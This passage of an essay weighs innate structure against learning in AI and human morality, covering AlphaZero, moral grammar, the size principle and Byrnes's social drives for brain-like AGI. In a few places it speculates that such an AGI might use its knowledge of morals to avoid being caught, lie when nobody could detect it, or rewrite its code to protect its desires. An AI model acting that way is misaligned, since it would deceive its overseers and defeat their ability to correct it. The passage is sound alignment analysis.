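Marcus writes the question for AI as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level by playing against itself, which seems to be a good argument for relying on experience. DeepMind had described its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as starting from a blank slate. Marcus objects that the programmers supplied the rules of each game, the layout of the board and a procedure for searching through possible moves and replies. They also used convolutional layers, which can recognise a pattern of stones anywhere on the board. For Go, they built in the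 fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference, but not for chess, where orientation matters.

DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had much less built-in structure than AlphaZero. It received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules or search procedure. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaZero's extra structure explains part of its success.

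Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. It was built with a search method and was told the rules, as a human beginner must be, but it had no human games to learn from and no advice on strategy. Its success therefore supports building in a good search method more than building in knowledge of how to play well.

Marcus proposed building ten things into AI with broader abilities, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality, the capacity to represent places and paths, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. In a 2017 debate at New York University, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that none of the ten needed to be innate.

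LeCun's best-known work nevertheless builds in one of them, translational invariance, which is the ability to recognise something wherever it appears in an image. A convolutional network's connections are partly hard-wired so that it applies the same small filter at every position and doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. In 1989, LeCun wrote that networks generalise better when they have more built-in knowledge of the task. That is compatible with his later position if built-in structure is useful but not necessary, which the comparison of transformers and convolutional networks on the chicks' task also suggests.

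A more general case against built-in knowledge is the "bitter lesson" of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Aw and colleagues summarise it as the view that effective learning machines do not need complex, hand-designed biases. They think this is true when data is abundant, but that a learner with limited data, such as a child, needs built-in structure. They add that evolution or an automated search could find this structure, which would make it a product of the bitter lesson rather than a violation of it. Marcus had already rejected the idea that evolution is a form of learning, because by that definition even Plato and Chomsky would count as believers in learning. This disagreement matters to a designer only if an automated search is a practical way to find the structure.

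Byrnes would build in more than Sutton would, but he would put almost no knowledge in the cortex. If the cortex is as uniform as he thinks, the main learning algorithm should be fairly simple compared with everything an adult brain can do. The large-scale wiring may be more complicated, but neuroscientists can map which regions connect to which, and engineers could copy much of that wiring without knowing why it evolved.

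### General learners in late 2026

General learners can now do much of what Marcus thought might require innate machinery. Language models can use variables, reason about causes and compare costs with benefits. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. LeCun's answer to Marcus's list of ten looks better on capability than it did in 2017.

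The same models still make elementary mistakes, which the exam is designed to measure. It has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related ones. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front with no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions, their average success rate was only 86%.

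Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbols. This is consistent with language being unusually easy for a general learner. However, the 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate, and it depends on which questions the test contains. Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so areas where models were already weak were more likely to be included.

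The result also doesn't show that the models lack something innate. Finding the mugs without steam takes careful looking, which is not on Spelke's list. Only 16 of the 544 questions concern common sense and basic physics, the category that covers object permanence. Better visual training might correct the mistakes just as effectively as built-in structure would.

These models also learned from far more data than a child receives, so their successes are evidence of capability but not of efficient learning. Whether a designer also needs efficiency depends on the task. AlphaZero could produce as many practice games as it needed, but a robot that learns to climb by falling will soon break. Marcus gives the example of a young ibex on a cliff, which is better off with a few innate responses than with a flexible system that must learn from life-threatening mistakes.

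Evolution may therefore have built in abilities that a general learner could have acquired, because learning them was too dangerous or too slow. Developers, unlike evolution, can let a robot fall in a simulation and then copy what it has learned into other robots. So even if chicks have innate knowledge of objects, a brain-like AGI would not necessarily need it.

### What each position would build in

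The last column of the table uses the earlier list of places where a bias can sit.

| Position | What to build in | What to leave to learning | Where the bias sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Representations of objects, places and causes; operations over variables | Skills that combine these, such as looking ahead in a game | Initial content, wiring, and learning and inference rules |
| Sutton | As little hand-designed structure as possible | Almost everything | Mainly a general learning rule |
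| LeCun, in 1989 and 2017 | Convolution where it helps, but none of Marcus's ten items by necessity | Objects, causes and the rest of the list | Wiring |
| Aw and colleagues | A prediction task that separates motion from appearance; short programs for using the predictions | All connection strengths | Learning and inference rules |
| Byrnes | A cortical learning algorithm, brain-like wiring, and settings that vary by region and age; innate circuits and drives outside the cortex | Everything the cortex knows, including grammar and objects | Wiring, learning and inference rules, hyperparameters, and signals for attention and reward; initial content only outside the cortex |

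If Marcus is right, developers will have to discover many mechanisms and make them work together, and a system that lacks one may be good at most things but poor at the rest. If Sutton is right, developers mainly need more data and computing power. In Byrnes's view, the hardest part of achieving competence is finding the cortical learning algorithm. A team that found that algorithm could make rapid progress on language, vision and planning at once, because it would not have to design each one separately.

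The evidence on vision best fits a middle position. Convolution, a well-chosen prediction task and practice on artificial waves all helped networks to see, and none of them required a stored description of any object. The chicks' failure to learn about teleporting is the strongest reason to think animals have something more, but it is unclear whether a machine would benefit from a bias that thousands of contrary examples cannot change.

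Developers could not easily write code that refers to a concept an AGI had learned, even if the AGI understood it perfectly. Suppose they want the AGI to cure Alzheimer's disease. Byrnes points out that if the system learns from scratch, its concept of a cure will lie somewhere inside a huge learned structure that is hard to interpret.

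## Whether moral rules are innate in the way grammar was said to be

Moral nativists hold that people are born with knowledge or constraints specific to morality. The best-known version takes its argument from linguistics. If the view is right, a brain-like AGI with only a general learning algorithm might misjudge moral cases that its experience didn't cover, however well it learned everything else.

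The philosopher John Rawls compared moral judgement to grammar in 1971, and the legal scholar John Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser later turned the comparison into a research programme. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (2008), Hauser, Young and Cushman argue that all humans have a moral faculty, which produces judgements from the causes and consequences of actions. Mikhail calls the innate part universal moral grammar.

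English speakers can reject a sentence they have never heard without being able to state the rule it breaks. People also judge unfamiliar moral cases quickly, and often can't say why. In *The Linguistic Analogy*, Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser (2010) expect a small set of unconscious rules to explain an apparently unlimited range of such judgements.

The proposed "moral faculty" is narrower than its name suggests. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), replying to critics in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, say that people recognise actions, intentions, causes and outcomes with abilities that serve many other purposes. Only the principles that combine this information into a verdict would be specific to morality. Hauser and his colleagues concede that they cannot yet say whether the principles they have found are specific to morality.

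### What people judge and what they can explain

The principle nativists cite most often is double effect. It holds that harming someone for the greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the means of achieving the good. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested it on visitors to a website. In each case, an out-of-control train would kill five people unless someone acted.

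| Who acts | What they do | Role of the harm to one person | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns the train onto a side track | Side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Shoves a heavy man in front of the train | Means of stopping the train | 11% |
| Oscar | Throws a switch | Side effect | 72% |
| Ned | Throws a switch | Means of saving the five | 56% |

Frank's case differs from Denise's in several ways, since Frank also touches the victim and creates a new threat. Oscar's and Ned's cases were designed to differ only in whether the harm was a means. In people's first answers, approval differed by 16 percentage points between Oscar and Ned (2,612 people) and by 78 between Denise and Frank (2,646 people), so double effect seems to be only one influence among several. Most people approved in each of the Oscar and Ned cases, and only 5.8% of people who read both in one session judged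 them differently.

The researchers also asked people who had approved of Denise's action but not Frank's to explain why. Of the 597 answers, they set aside 267 that were blank or added facts to the story. They accepted any real difference between the cases as an adequate explanation, but 70% of the remaining answers did not mention one. Some people cited a gut feeling. Others counted lives in one case and said that killing is wrong in the other, without reconciling the two.

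This is good evidence that people use distinctions they cannot state, but weaker evidence that the distinctions are innate. People learn many things unconsciously, as Saffran's infants did when they picked out "words" from the statistics of an artificial language. The pattern appeared in every group large enough to test, regardless of age, religion or education. But all the participants read English, and most of those in the comparison between Denise and Frank were American, so they could have learned similar rules from similar cultures.

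Some of the distinctions are easier to put into words than others. In a further study of about 300 people, which Hauser and colleagues describe in their reply, 80% could explain why they judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, but only 30% could explain the distinction between means and side effects. The argument from unconscious knowledge is therefore much stronger for double effect than for acts and omissions.

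### The poverty of the moral stimulus

To apply double effect, a child must track goals, means, side effects and basic wrongs such as battery. As the philosopher Theresa Lopez (2018) explains in *Learning Moral Rules*, Mikhail finds it implausible that children become sensitive to such abstract properties through teaching or experience. This is the moral version of the poverty of the stimulus argument.

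Dwyer's version concerns the difference between moral and conventional rules. A teacher's permission would make it fine to wear pyjamas to school, but not to hit a classmate. Between the ages of two and three, children begin to show sensitivity to this difference. Parents don't explain it, they punish children for breaking both kinds of rule, and parenting styles vary widely. Dwyer concludes that children must have an innate capacity to draw the distinction.

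The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, replies that parents do provide the evidence, because they respond differently to the two kinds of offence. They tend to assert their power and appeal to rights when a child breaks a moral rule, and to reason about social order when a child breaks a conventional one. Other children may laugh at a child in pyjamas, but they get angry with one who starts fights.

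Prinz's reply shows that the evidence is richer than Dwyer assumed, but it doesn't quite show that children get that evidence in time. The research on parents that Prinz cites covers three-year-olds, and some children draw the distinction earlier. Prinz presumes that younger children's parents behave the same way.

A child must also extend what it learns to offences it has never seen, such as embezzlement. Prinz thinks that a general instruction not to harm others is enough for many of these cases, and challenges nativists to name an inference that children make without sufficient instruction. Linguistic nativists can answer the equivalent challenge by citing parasitic gaps, which neural networks failed to learn from about as many words as a child hears. Moral nativists need a comparable measure of what children see and hear.

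### Innate rules or an innate way of learning them

Universal moral rules would be another sign of innateness, but Prinz finds few. Nearly every society restricts violence, yet societies have permitted torture, raids on neighbours and painful initiations. If the universal rule is only "do not harm people unless your culture allows it", it has very little content.

Norms of sharing also vary. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money with another, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Western players offer about 45% on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the average was 26% and the most common offer was 15%. Only 44% of the cultures in one large sample had an explicit taboo against incest within the immediate family, even though such a taboo looks like an obvious candidate for an innate rule. Prinz suggests that people may have an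 innate tendency to avoid incest, but that this tendency becomes a moral rule only through culture.

Variation of this kind counts against an innate, fixed list of moral rules, but it is less of a problem for a theory in which only the means of acquiring rules is innate. Prinz compares this possibility to the starling, which can copy the songs of many other birds using an ability that evolved for learning songs.

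*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) proposes an account of this type. One mechanism identifies and learns the surrounding community's norms. Another stores them and makes people want to comply with them for their own sake. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* describes similar theories, some of which add a tendency to learn from high-status people. None of these theories requires a child to be born knowing that harm is worse as a means than as a side effect.

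It is still a form of nativism, though. According to Heyes (2023), researchers in this tradition believe that the mental processes behind norms are genetically inherited and specific to norms. Prinz accepts much less. He thinks children have innate emotions such as anger and disgust, which evolved for other purposes, and that adults everywhere use punishment to attach these emotions to forbidden behaviour. An innate emotion would then contribute to morality without being specific to it, much as an ability to share attention contributes to language.

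### How a few examples can favour a narrow rule

Critics of moral nativism also need to explain how children learn such fine distinctions from so few examples. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation based on the size principle, which researchers had already used to explain how children learn words.

Lopez, who worked on that paper, gives an example from word learning. Three- and four-year-olds who hear a new word for one Dalmatian apply it to dogs in general, but if they hear it for three Dalmatians, they apply it only to Dalmatians. Both meanings fit all three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three were Dalmatians.

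The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose that a rule covers *N* equally likely kinds of case and that each example is a random draw from them. The probability of any particular series of *n* examples is then (1/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the examples fit both a narrow rule and a wider one, the likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow rule is

(size of wider rule ÷ size of narrow rule)<sup>*n*</sup>

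A child might have to work out whether a classroom rule about mess is narrow or wide. The narrow rule forbids making a mess and covers two kinds of case, spilling paint and dropping crumbs. The wider rule covers these and four more, such as walking past a spill that someone else caused. The child sees the teacher point out four violations, all involving making a mess. The probability of these examples is (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 16, under the narrow rule and (1/6)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 1,296, under the wider one. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 81 to 1 (3<sup>4</sup>). A child who began with odds of 20 to 1 for the wider rule would end up favouring the narrow rule by about 4 to 1.

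A single example of the teacher scolding someone for walking past a spill would rule out the narrow rule, barring a mistake. The experiments by Nichols and colleagues fit this pattern. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants learned an unfamiliar rule from examples of people breaking it. If every example showed someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to new actions and outcomes of the same kind, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. They applied it to omissions only if some of the examples showed omissions.

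Children seem to hear the kind of evidence this inference needs. The philosopher Joshua May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, reports that in recorded conversations, adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or should not do. A child who hears "don't break promises" but never "stop other people breaking promises" has reason to infer the narrower rule. Nichols explains double effect in the same way, since the harms a person intends are a subset of those the person foresees. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir extend the account to rules that protect only one's own group, which people could learn without an innate tribal bias.

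However, the size principle cannot be the whole explanation. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss the finding that participants inferred a rule against causing an outcome, but not against allowing it, from one example of someone intentionally causing it. In the classroom example, one violation would favour the narrow rule by only 3 to 1, so participants probably also had a prior in favour of rules against causing an outcome rather than allowing it.

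Nativists could say that this prior is innate. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it, because most of the rules they meet apply to actions and they come to expect that of new rules. Anyone able to take part in such an experiment has already learned many rules, so the result fits both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to test very young children, or people who grew up with mostly rules that cover more than actions.

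The calculation also depends on how examples reach the learner. If a teacher reacts to whatever a child does, and the child makes four messes, both rules predict four scoldings, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for "The boy is smiling". Alternatively, teachers who enforce the wider rule might mostly mention actions because actions are easier to notice. If actions make up 80% of their examples, four examples of actions favour the narrow rule by only (1 ÷ 0.8)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.4 to 1. So researchers need to know how adults choose which violations to point out, as well as how many violations children witness.

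### Where the hypotheses come from

Nativists reply that the child in these calculations must already have concepts of agents, causes, intentions and wrongdoing in order to compare a rule against causing harm with a rule against allowing it. The size principle selects among rules that the child can already represent and doesn't explain how the child came to represent them. The calculations also show only that children could learn the rules this way, whereas nativists usually argue that such learning is unlikely rather than impossible.

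The point about concepts is correct, but it supports universal moral grammar less than it might seem to. Hauser and colleagues themselves hold that people represent actions, intentions and causes with abilities that are not specific to morality. If so, those general abilities supply most of the hypothesis space, and nativists would have to show that the rest, perhaps the concept of wrongness or of a rule, is specific to morality. Similarly, Perfors and colleagues' idealised grammar learner could represent nested phrases from the start but had no innate preference for them.

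A better nativist objection is that the experiments cover only simple rules, while ordinary moral judgement also involves self-defence, duress, honest mistakes, negligence and the duty to rescue. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or careless side effects, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning must explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. On Nichols's account, children can learn wide rules from suitable examples, but researchers would have to find those examples in children's experience to show that they do.

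People also come to reject rules they learned. Americans' attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades across many age groups and religious denominations. May attributes much of this change to people noticing that they respected a gay relative or friend while condemning others for being gay. This reasoning about consistency differs from both the size principle and the growth of a fixed moral grammar.

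### What language models can show about moral learning

May suggests that AI could test Nichols's theory. If a system failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, that would be some evidence against the theory. Success would support the theory without proving that children learn the same way.

Today's large language models can answer moral questions about new situations, even though their developers did not give them a universal moral grammar. But their training text contains far more moral argument than any child hears, including philosophers' discussions of these train cases. Developers also train chatbots further on which answers people prefer, and this may partly shape the chatbots' moral judgements. These models show that a learner can learn to make moral judgements without an innate moral grammar, but they don't show whether a child's experience would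 be enough.

A fairer test would follow the child-scale experiments on grammar. Researchers would choose a moral distinction, such as whether a harm is a means or a side effect, and train a model on tens of millions of words of ordinary conversation with explicit discussion of that distinction removed. They would then present the model with pairs of new cases that differ only in that respect. Failure would be hard to interpret, because text leaves out much of what children learn from, such as an angry face or a crying playmate.

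### Knowing a rule and caring about it

All this evidence concerns what people judge to be right or wrong. Hauser and colleagues state that their study of the train cases is about judgement, not behaviour. The distinction matters less for grammar, because people who want to be understood already have a reason to follow its rules. Moral rules often require people to give up something they want, so a person can know what a rule forbids and still break it.

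Prinz would object that someone who merely knows what others forbid has not made a moral judgement. In Prinz's view, thinking an action wrong means being disposed to feel guilty for doing it and angry at others who do it. Psychopaths, who have a profound deficit in negative emotions, reportedly treat moral rules as mere conventions. This suggests that emotion affects how people understand moral rules as well as whether they follow them.

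The separation between knowledge and emotion is clearer in some patients with brain damage. Hauser and colleagues describe six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that links emotion to decisions. These patients were more willing than others to approve of throwing a man off a bridge to save five people. But they judged easier cases normally, including some that most people find emotional, so they had kept much of their moral knowledge.

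Nichols, in *Rational Rules*, gives a different reason to doubt that people can know a rule without being motivated to follow it. He argues that a basic form of representing a rule automatically brings motivation, because people are built to follow rules in general. That may be true of humans, but it describes an extra feature of human psychology, much like the motivating mechanism that Sripada and Stich propose. The size principle produces only a belief about what a rule covers. A card cheat needs to know the rules of the game at least as well as an honest player does, and a traveller can use the size principle to learn another country's rules of dress without wanting to obey them at home.

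A brain-like AGI could therefore learn human moral rules accurately, including distinctions that most people cannot put into words, without any reason of its own to follow them. If it also lacked the social drives that make people care about others, it could use the same knowledge to predict who would object to its actions and to avoid being caught.

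## How much of a brain-like AGI's values would be learned

People seem to follow moral rules partly because of innate drives. Language learning is a simple example of how such drives work, because a child has to take an interest in speech before learning much from it.

### An innate interest in speech

Vouloumanos and Werker (2007), in *Listening to language at birth*, gave newborns a pacifier that triggered a sound when they sucked hard on it. The babies sucked more to hear nonsense syllables than to hear artificial sounds that resembled speech in pitch and timing. A follow-up, *The tuning of human neonates' preference for speech* (2010), found that newborns were as keen to hear rhesus monkey calls as speech, whereas three-month-olds preferred speech. Newborns may therefore start with an interest in many kinds of voices, which experience then narrows. Some of that interest could come from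 hearing their mother in the womb.

Whether the speaker is present also matters. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003), nine-month-old American infants spent 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with them. Afterwards, these infants were better at telling two Mandarin sounds apart than infants whose sessions had been in English. Video or audio recordings of the same speakers and material had no effect on other infants.

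A live speaker may hold an infant's attention or make listening more rewarding, but also gives more information by looking at a toy while naming it and by responding to the infant. A later experiment helps to separate these explanations. In *Two are better than one*, Lytle, Garcia-Sierra and Kuhl (2018) let nine-month-olds start Mandarin videos by touching a screen. Brain recordings showed clearer signs of learning in infants paired with another infant than in those who were alone. The second infant knew no Mandarin, so company must have helped in some way other than by giving information about the language, perhaps by making the infants more alert or motivated.

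None of this requires innate grammar. A crude bias in attention can also lead a learner to sophisticated concepts, as in a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that Asterisk describes. The model starts with a detector for events in which one thing sets another in motion, and learns that the mover is usually a hand. If it also has a face detector that draws attention to the eyes, and a built-in assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands, it can learn to tell where a person is looking. A child who can do that has a good clue to what an unfamiliar word refers to.

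Byrnes suspects that a brain-like AGI would need a built-in interest of this kind. In *Two Subsystems*, he worries that a system with only a curiosity drive might keep looking for deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Developers might be able to switch both drives off later, since a system that understands the world and has goals will look for information because it is useful.

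### How a taste becomes a desire

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes innate drives, rewards and desires. An innate drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. A reward is a positive or negative signal that such a circuit produces. Eating cheese causes rewards in a hungry mouse's brain, but the cheese itself isn't a reward in this sense. A desire is a learned concept that has become motivating because it was active just before a reward.

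Chocolate shows how the three are connected. Genes can wire the tongue's sweetness receptors to a circuit that produces reward, because both ends of the connection are in predictable places. The genes contain nothing about chocolate, so the child has to learn to want it:

1. The child eats some chocolate, and the sweet taste triggers a reward.
2. The cortex, which is already learning what chocolate looks and smells like, learns that this pattern comes before the reward.
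3. The thought of chocolate now predicts a reward, so plans that involve chocolate become appealing before the child tastes anything.

A simple learning rule captures the second step:

new prediction = old prediction + α × (reward − old prediction)

Here α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5 and each piece of chocolate gives a reward of 1, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the manufacturer then replaces the chocolate with a bitter version that gives no reward, the prediction falls to 0.44 and then 0.22. Byrnes draws the general lesson that a desire lasts only if it reflects a real and persistent pattern in the rewards, which matters a great deal for kindness.

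What an animal learns to want depends on which parts of its brain receive rewards, as well as on what triggers those rewards. Byrnes's imagined bird has an innate standard for judging its own song. As he points out in *Reward Is Not Enough*, if the bird got more reward for singing better, a bad singer would find practice unrewarding and look for food instead, although it needs practice most. If the bird got more reward for singing badly, it would practise a lot and learn to sing badly. The solution is to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for better notes, and the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song is poor.

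In real songbirds, the standard is partly learned. Young birds memorise the song of an older tutor and compare their own attempts with it. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) recall their earlier experiments, in which they distorted what adult zebra finches heard of their own singing. Dopamine in a brain area involved in singing tracked how good the performance seemed. According to Asterisk, the same circuits suppress these error signals when a bird sings to a mate. So the bird probably inherits a drive to match a tutor and the machinery for doing so, more than a particular song. Children could acquire moral standards in a similar way, through an innate drive to adopt the standards of people they admire.

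### The difficulty of pointing to fairness

Suppose Alice gets two cookies and another child gets one, and the second child is indignant. The second child's cortex represents the situation as activity in some set of neurons, but which neurons depends on what that child has learned. Genes therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to a circuit for indignation. The hypothalamus and brainstem do not represent the concept of a cookie. Philosophers and cognitive scientists call this kind of difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

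In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the genome cannot point to concepts such as death, cheating or high status, just as programmers cannot point in advance to an AI's learned concept of a tree. The genome can wire up a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive along predictable paths, but it cannot directly wire up one for the thought that someone is running a scam. Turner concludes that human values must grow out of fairly simple innate circuits combined with learning.

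One objection is that brains might organise themselves so consistently that the concept of a person always forms in the same position relative to the early visual areas, so genes could specify connections to that position. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout, yet these people care about others as much as anyone does. Another objection is that a concept could be identified by its behaviour instead of its location. For instance, a few crude innate examples of a tree could reveal which neurons respond to trees. This is a good objection to the claim that learned concepts are inaccessible in every sense, but not to Turner's narrower point that genes cannot hardwire a connection to a concept whose location isn't fixed in advance.

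Byrnes's solution resembles the second objection. His standard example, from *Inner alignment in the brain*, is the fear of spiders. A visual system in the midbrain detects a small dark thing scuttling nearby, speeds up the heart and turns the head. According to Byrnes, other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn which patterns in the cortex tend to come before this reaction. In time they respond to the word "spider", or to the news that there's one behind you, and trigger the reaction themselves. The midbrain gets only a signal that its spider reaction is appropriate, and never learns what a spider is.

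Attention ensures that a reaction gets linked to the right concept. Suppose someone is daydreaming about a concert when a spider appears. If the brain linked the fear to whatever the person was already thinking about, concerts would become frightening. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that the midbrain first forces attention onto the spider, and that the Thought Assessors learn mainly while attention is there.

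Fairness is harder because it has no simple visual cue. Byrnes suggested in 2019 that a child's cortex first learns to predict the child's own feelings and then reuses the same model to predict other people's. The prospect of getting one cookie would produce a signal of mild pleasure, and the thought of Alice getting two would produce a signal of greater pleasure. An innate circuit that received both signals could respond with indignation. That response would teach the cortex which situations count as unfair, much as a sweet taste teaches it which foods are worth having. Byrnes called this wild speculation, and an obvious gap was how the innate circuit would tell that the greater pleasure was Alice's.

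### Byrnes's account of social drives

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a revision of his 2024 paper, tries to fill the gap. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking by switching on a signal that means roughly "thinking of another person". Thought Assessors learn to switch it on even when the person is absent. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body, so the innate circuits treat any feeling the cortex represents in that moment as the other person's. All this would happen within a fraction of a second. Byrnes warns that people rarely notice such lapses in attention. If so, introspection cannot tell us whether he is right.

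Your brain then produces one of four kinds of reward, depending on whether it classes the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is a friend | The other person is an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about something else | Sympathy Reward: wanting them to be happy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting them to suffer |
| Thinking about oneself | Approval Reward: wanting them to like and admire one | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick a fight |

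One circuit would produce all four, and a further signal of how important the other person seems would make the reaction stronger or weaker.

Sympathy Reward makes people feel bad at the sight of suffering. They can get relief by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, or ceasing to see the sufferer as a person. Byrnes thinks that people do all of these things. Even without such evasions, Sympathy Reward motivates people to give others pleasure rather than what they want. In his most recent account, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he suggests that a powerful AGI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin.

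Approval Reward has the opposite effect. People who want their friends and heroes to think well of them come to take pride in being honest, being helpful and respecting other people's wishes, and they adopt the norms of those they admire. This would explain the motivating mechanism that Sripada and Stich propose, with no need for a drive devoted to norms. It doesn't explain how norms begin, since nobody can win approval for following a rule before others care about it. Some other motive, such as sympathy for the victims of harm, would have to start a norm.

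Asterisk's largely favourable essay describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details". It cites a finding that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types, as one would expect if evolution had built many specialised drives there. Researchers have also identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make an isolated animal seek company. This is good evidence that some social drives are innate and located roughly where Byrnes puts them, though it does not test his explanation of how the brain recognises someone else's feelings. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the circuits that learn to predict them, but regards his specific social circuits as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

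### Why a loving upbringing is not enough

In Byrnes's view, appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience produce an AGI with prosocial goals. Many newcomers to the subject suggest leaving out the instincts and simply raising the AGI in a loving family. He replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and some of those people lost limbs. A human child becomes affectionate when shown affection because it has evolved circuits that produce this response. An AGI without them could learn all about its parents' kindness, much as it might learn about the weather, and remain indifferent to it.

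The second term matters too, since people from very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and children who grow up in severe neglect may never recover fully. But Byrnes doubts that a good childhood would permanently set an AGI's values, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning, as people do after they leave home, and would drop habits that no longer suited its drives. A bad childhood could still do lasting damage if the AGI took irreversible actions early on or rewrote its own code to protect the desires it had at the time. Byrnes guesses that a loving family would probably work if the AGI had the right instincts, though he thinks it is too early to say.

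Designers could leave those instincts out and give an AGI drives unlike any human's. Byrnes points to sociopaths who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but are otherwise highly capable. This suggests that an AGI without these instincts would not be noticeably less intelligent, so commercial pressure alone would not lead developers to include them. Many developers would most like to install a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to write it. What a supervisor wants is a learned concept, which is hard to specify in code for the same reason that fairness is hard to specify in genes.

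Copying human drives would also cause problems. Byrnes would leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, and he thinks the circuits are separate enough to allow this, though probably with side effects. An AGI would also lack a human body and might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a human brain has real ones, so we couldn't assume that the same drives would have the same effects. If its detectors for other people were slightly wrong, it might be indifferent to humans or devote itself to the welfare of teddy bears.

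Honesty is a particular worry. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. An AGI far more powerful than anyone around it might know that nobody could catch it, and so might stop being honest. But Byrnes notes that people also care how they would look to someone who cannot find out, such as a fictional hero, so pride can survive without any risk of exposure. He says he has gone back and forth on whether the problem is real.

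*Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward function produces agents that aren't ruthless. But humans have mostly lived among others of roughly equal power, and it is unclear how much their good behaviour depends on that.

### What twin studies show about values

Turner and Quintin Pope built the inaccessibility argument into shard theory, which holds that human values are learned habits of thought that develop from crude innate reward circuits. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that this comes too close to a blank slate. Genes can build a spine or a heart without having access to it, so Miller sees no reason why they would need access to a value to build one.

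The comparison misses part of Turner's point. A gene can only connect a reward to something it can reliably reach, and a learned concept, unlike a spine, may develop in different places in different people.

Miller's evidence from behaviour genetics is harder to dismiss. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, and researchers estimate it by methods such as comparing identical and non-identical twins. A 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits. The figure for political values is about 40%, and Miller cites similar research on religious belief, sensitivity to injustice and attitudes to dishonesty. Growing up in the same family usually makes much less difference than genes do.

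But a value can be both heritable and learned. Suppose that people's concern for strangers is the sum of two independent parts, the strength of an innate sympathy drive and the effect of experience, and that each part varies equally between people. Then

heritability = variance due to the drive ÷ total variance = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5

This matches the average in the twin studies, although everyone in the example had to learn what a stranger is. Political views must work in a similar way, because a gene can't contain the concept of a party that was founded after the gene evolved. Heritability can also be zero for an entirely innate trait. If everyone had an equally strong sympathy drive, it would explain none of the differences between people.

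Twin studies therefore refute the idea that upbringing alone determines values, but neither Turner nor Byrnes believes that. The studies lend some support to Byrnes's doubts about a loving family, since ordinary differences between homes seem to have little lasting effect. But this evidence comes from human children in a fairly normal range of homes, usually within a single culture, so we can infer little from it about extreme neglect or about a machine.

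### How many motives evolution supplied

Evolutionary psychologists such as Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby expect a richer set of innate motives than shard theory does. One of their better examples is the Westermarck effect, a sexual aversion between people who grew up together as young children. It presumably evolved to prevent incest, but genes could produce it by attaching the aversion to whoever is around during a certain period of childhood, without any concept of a sibling.

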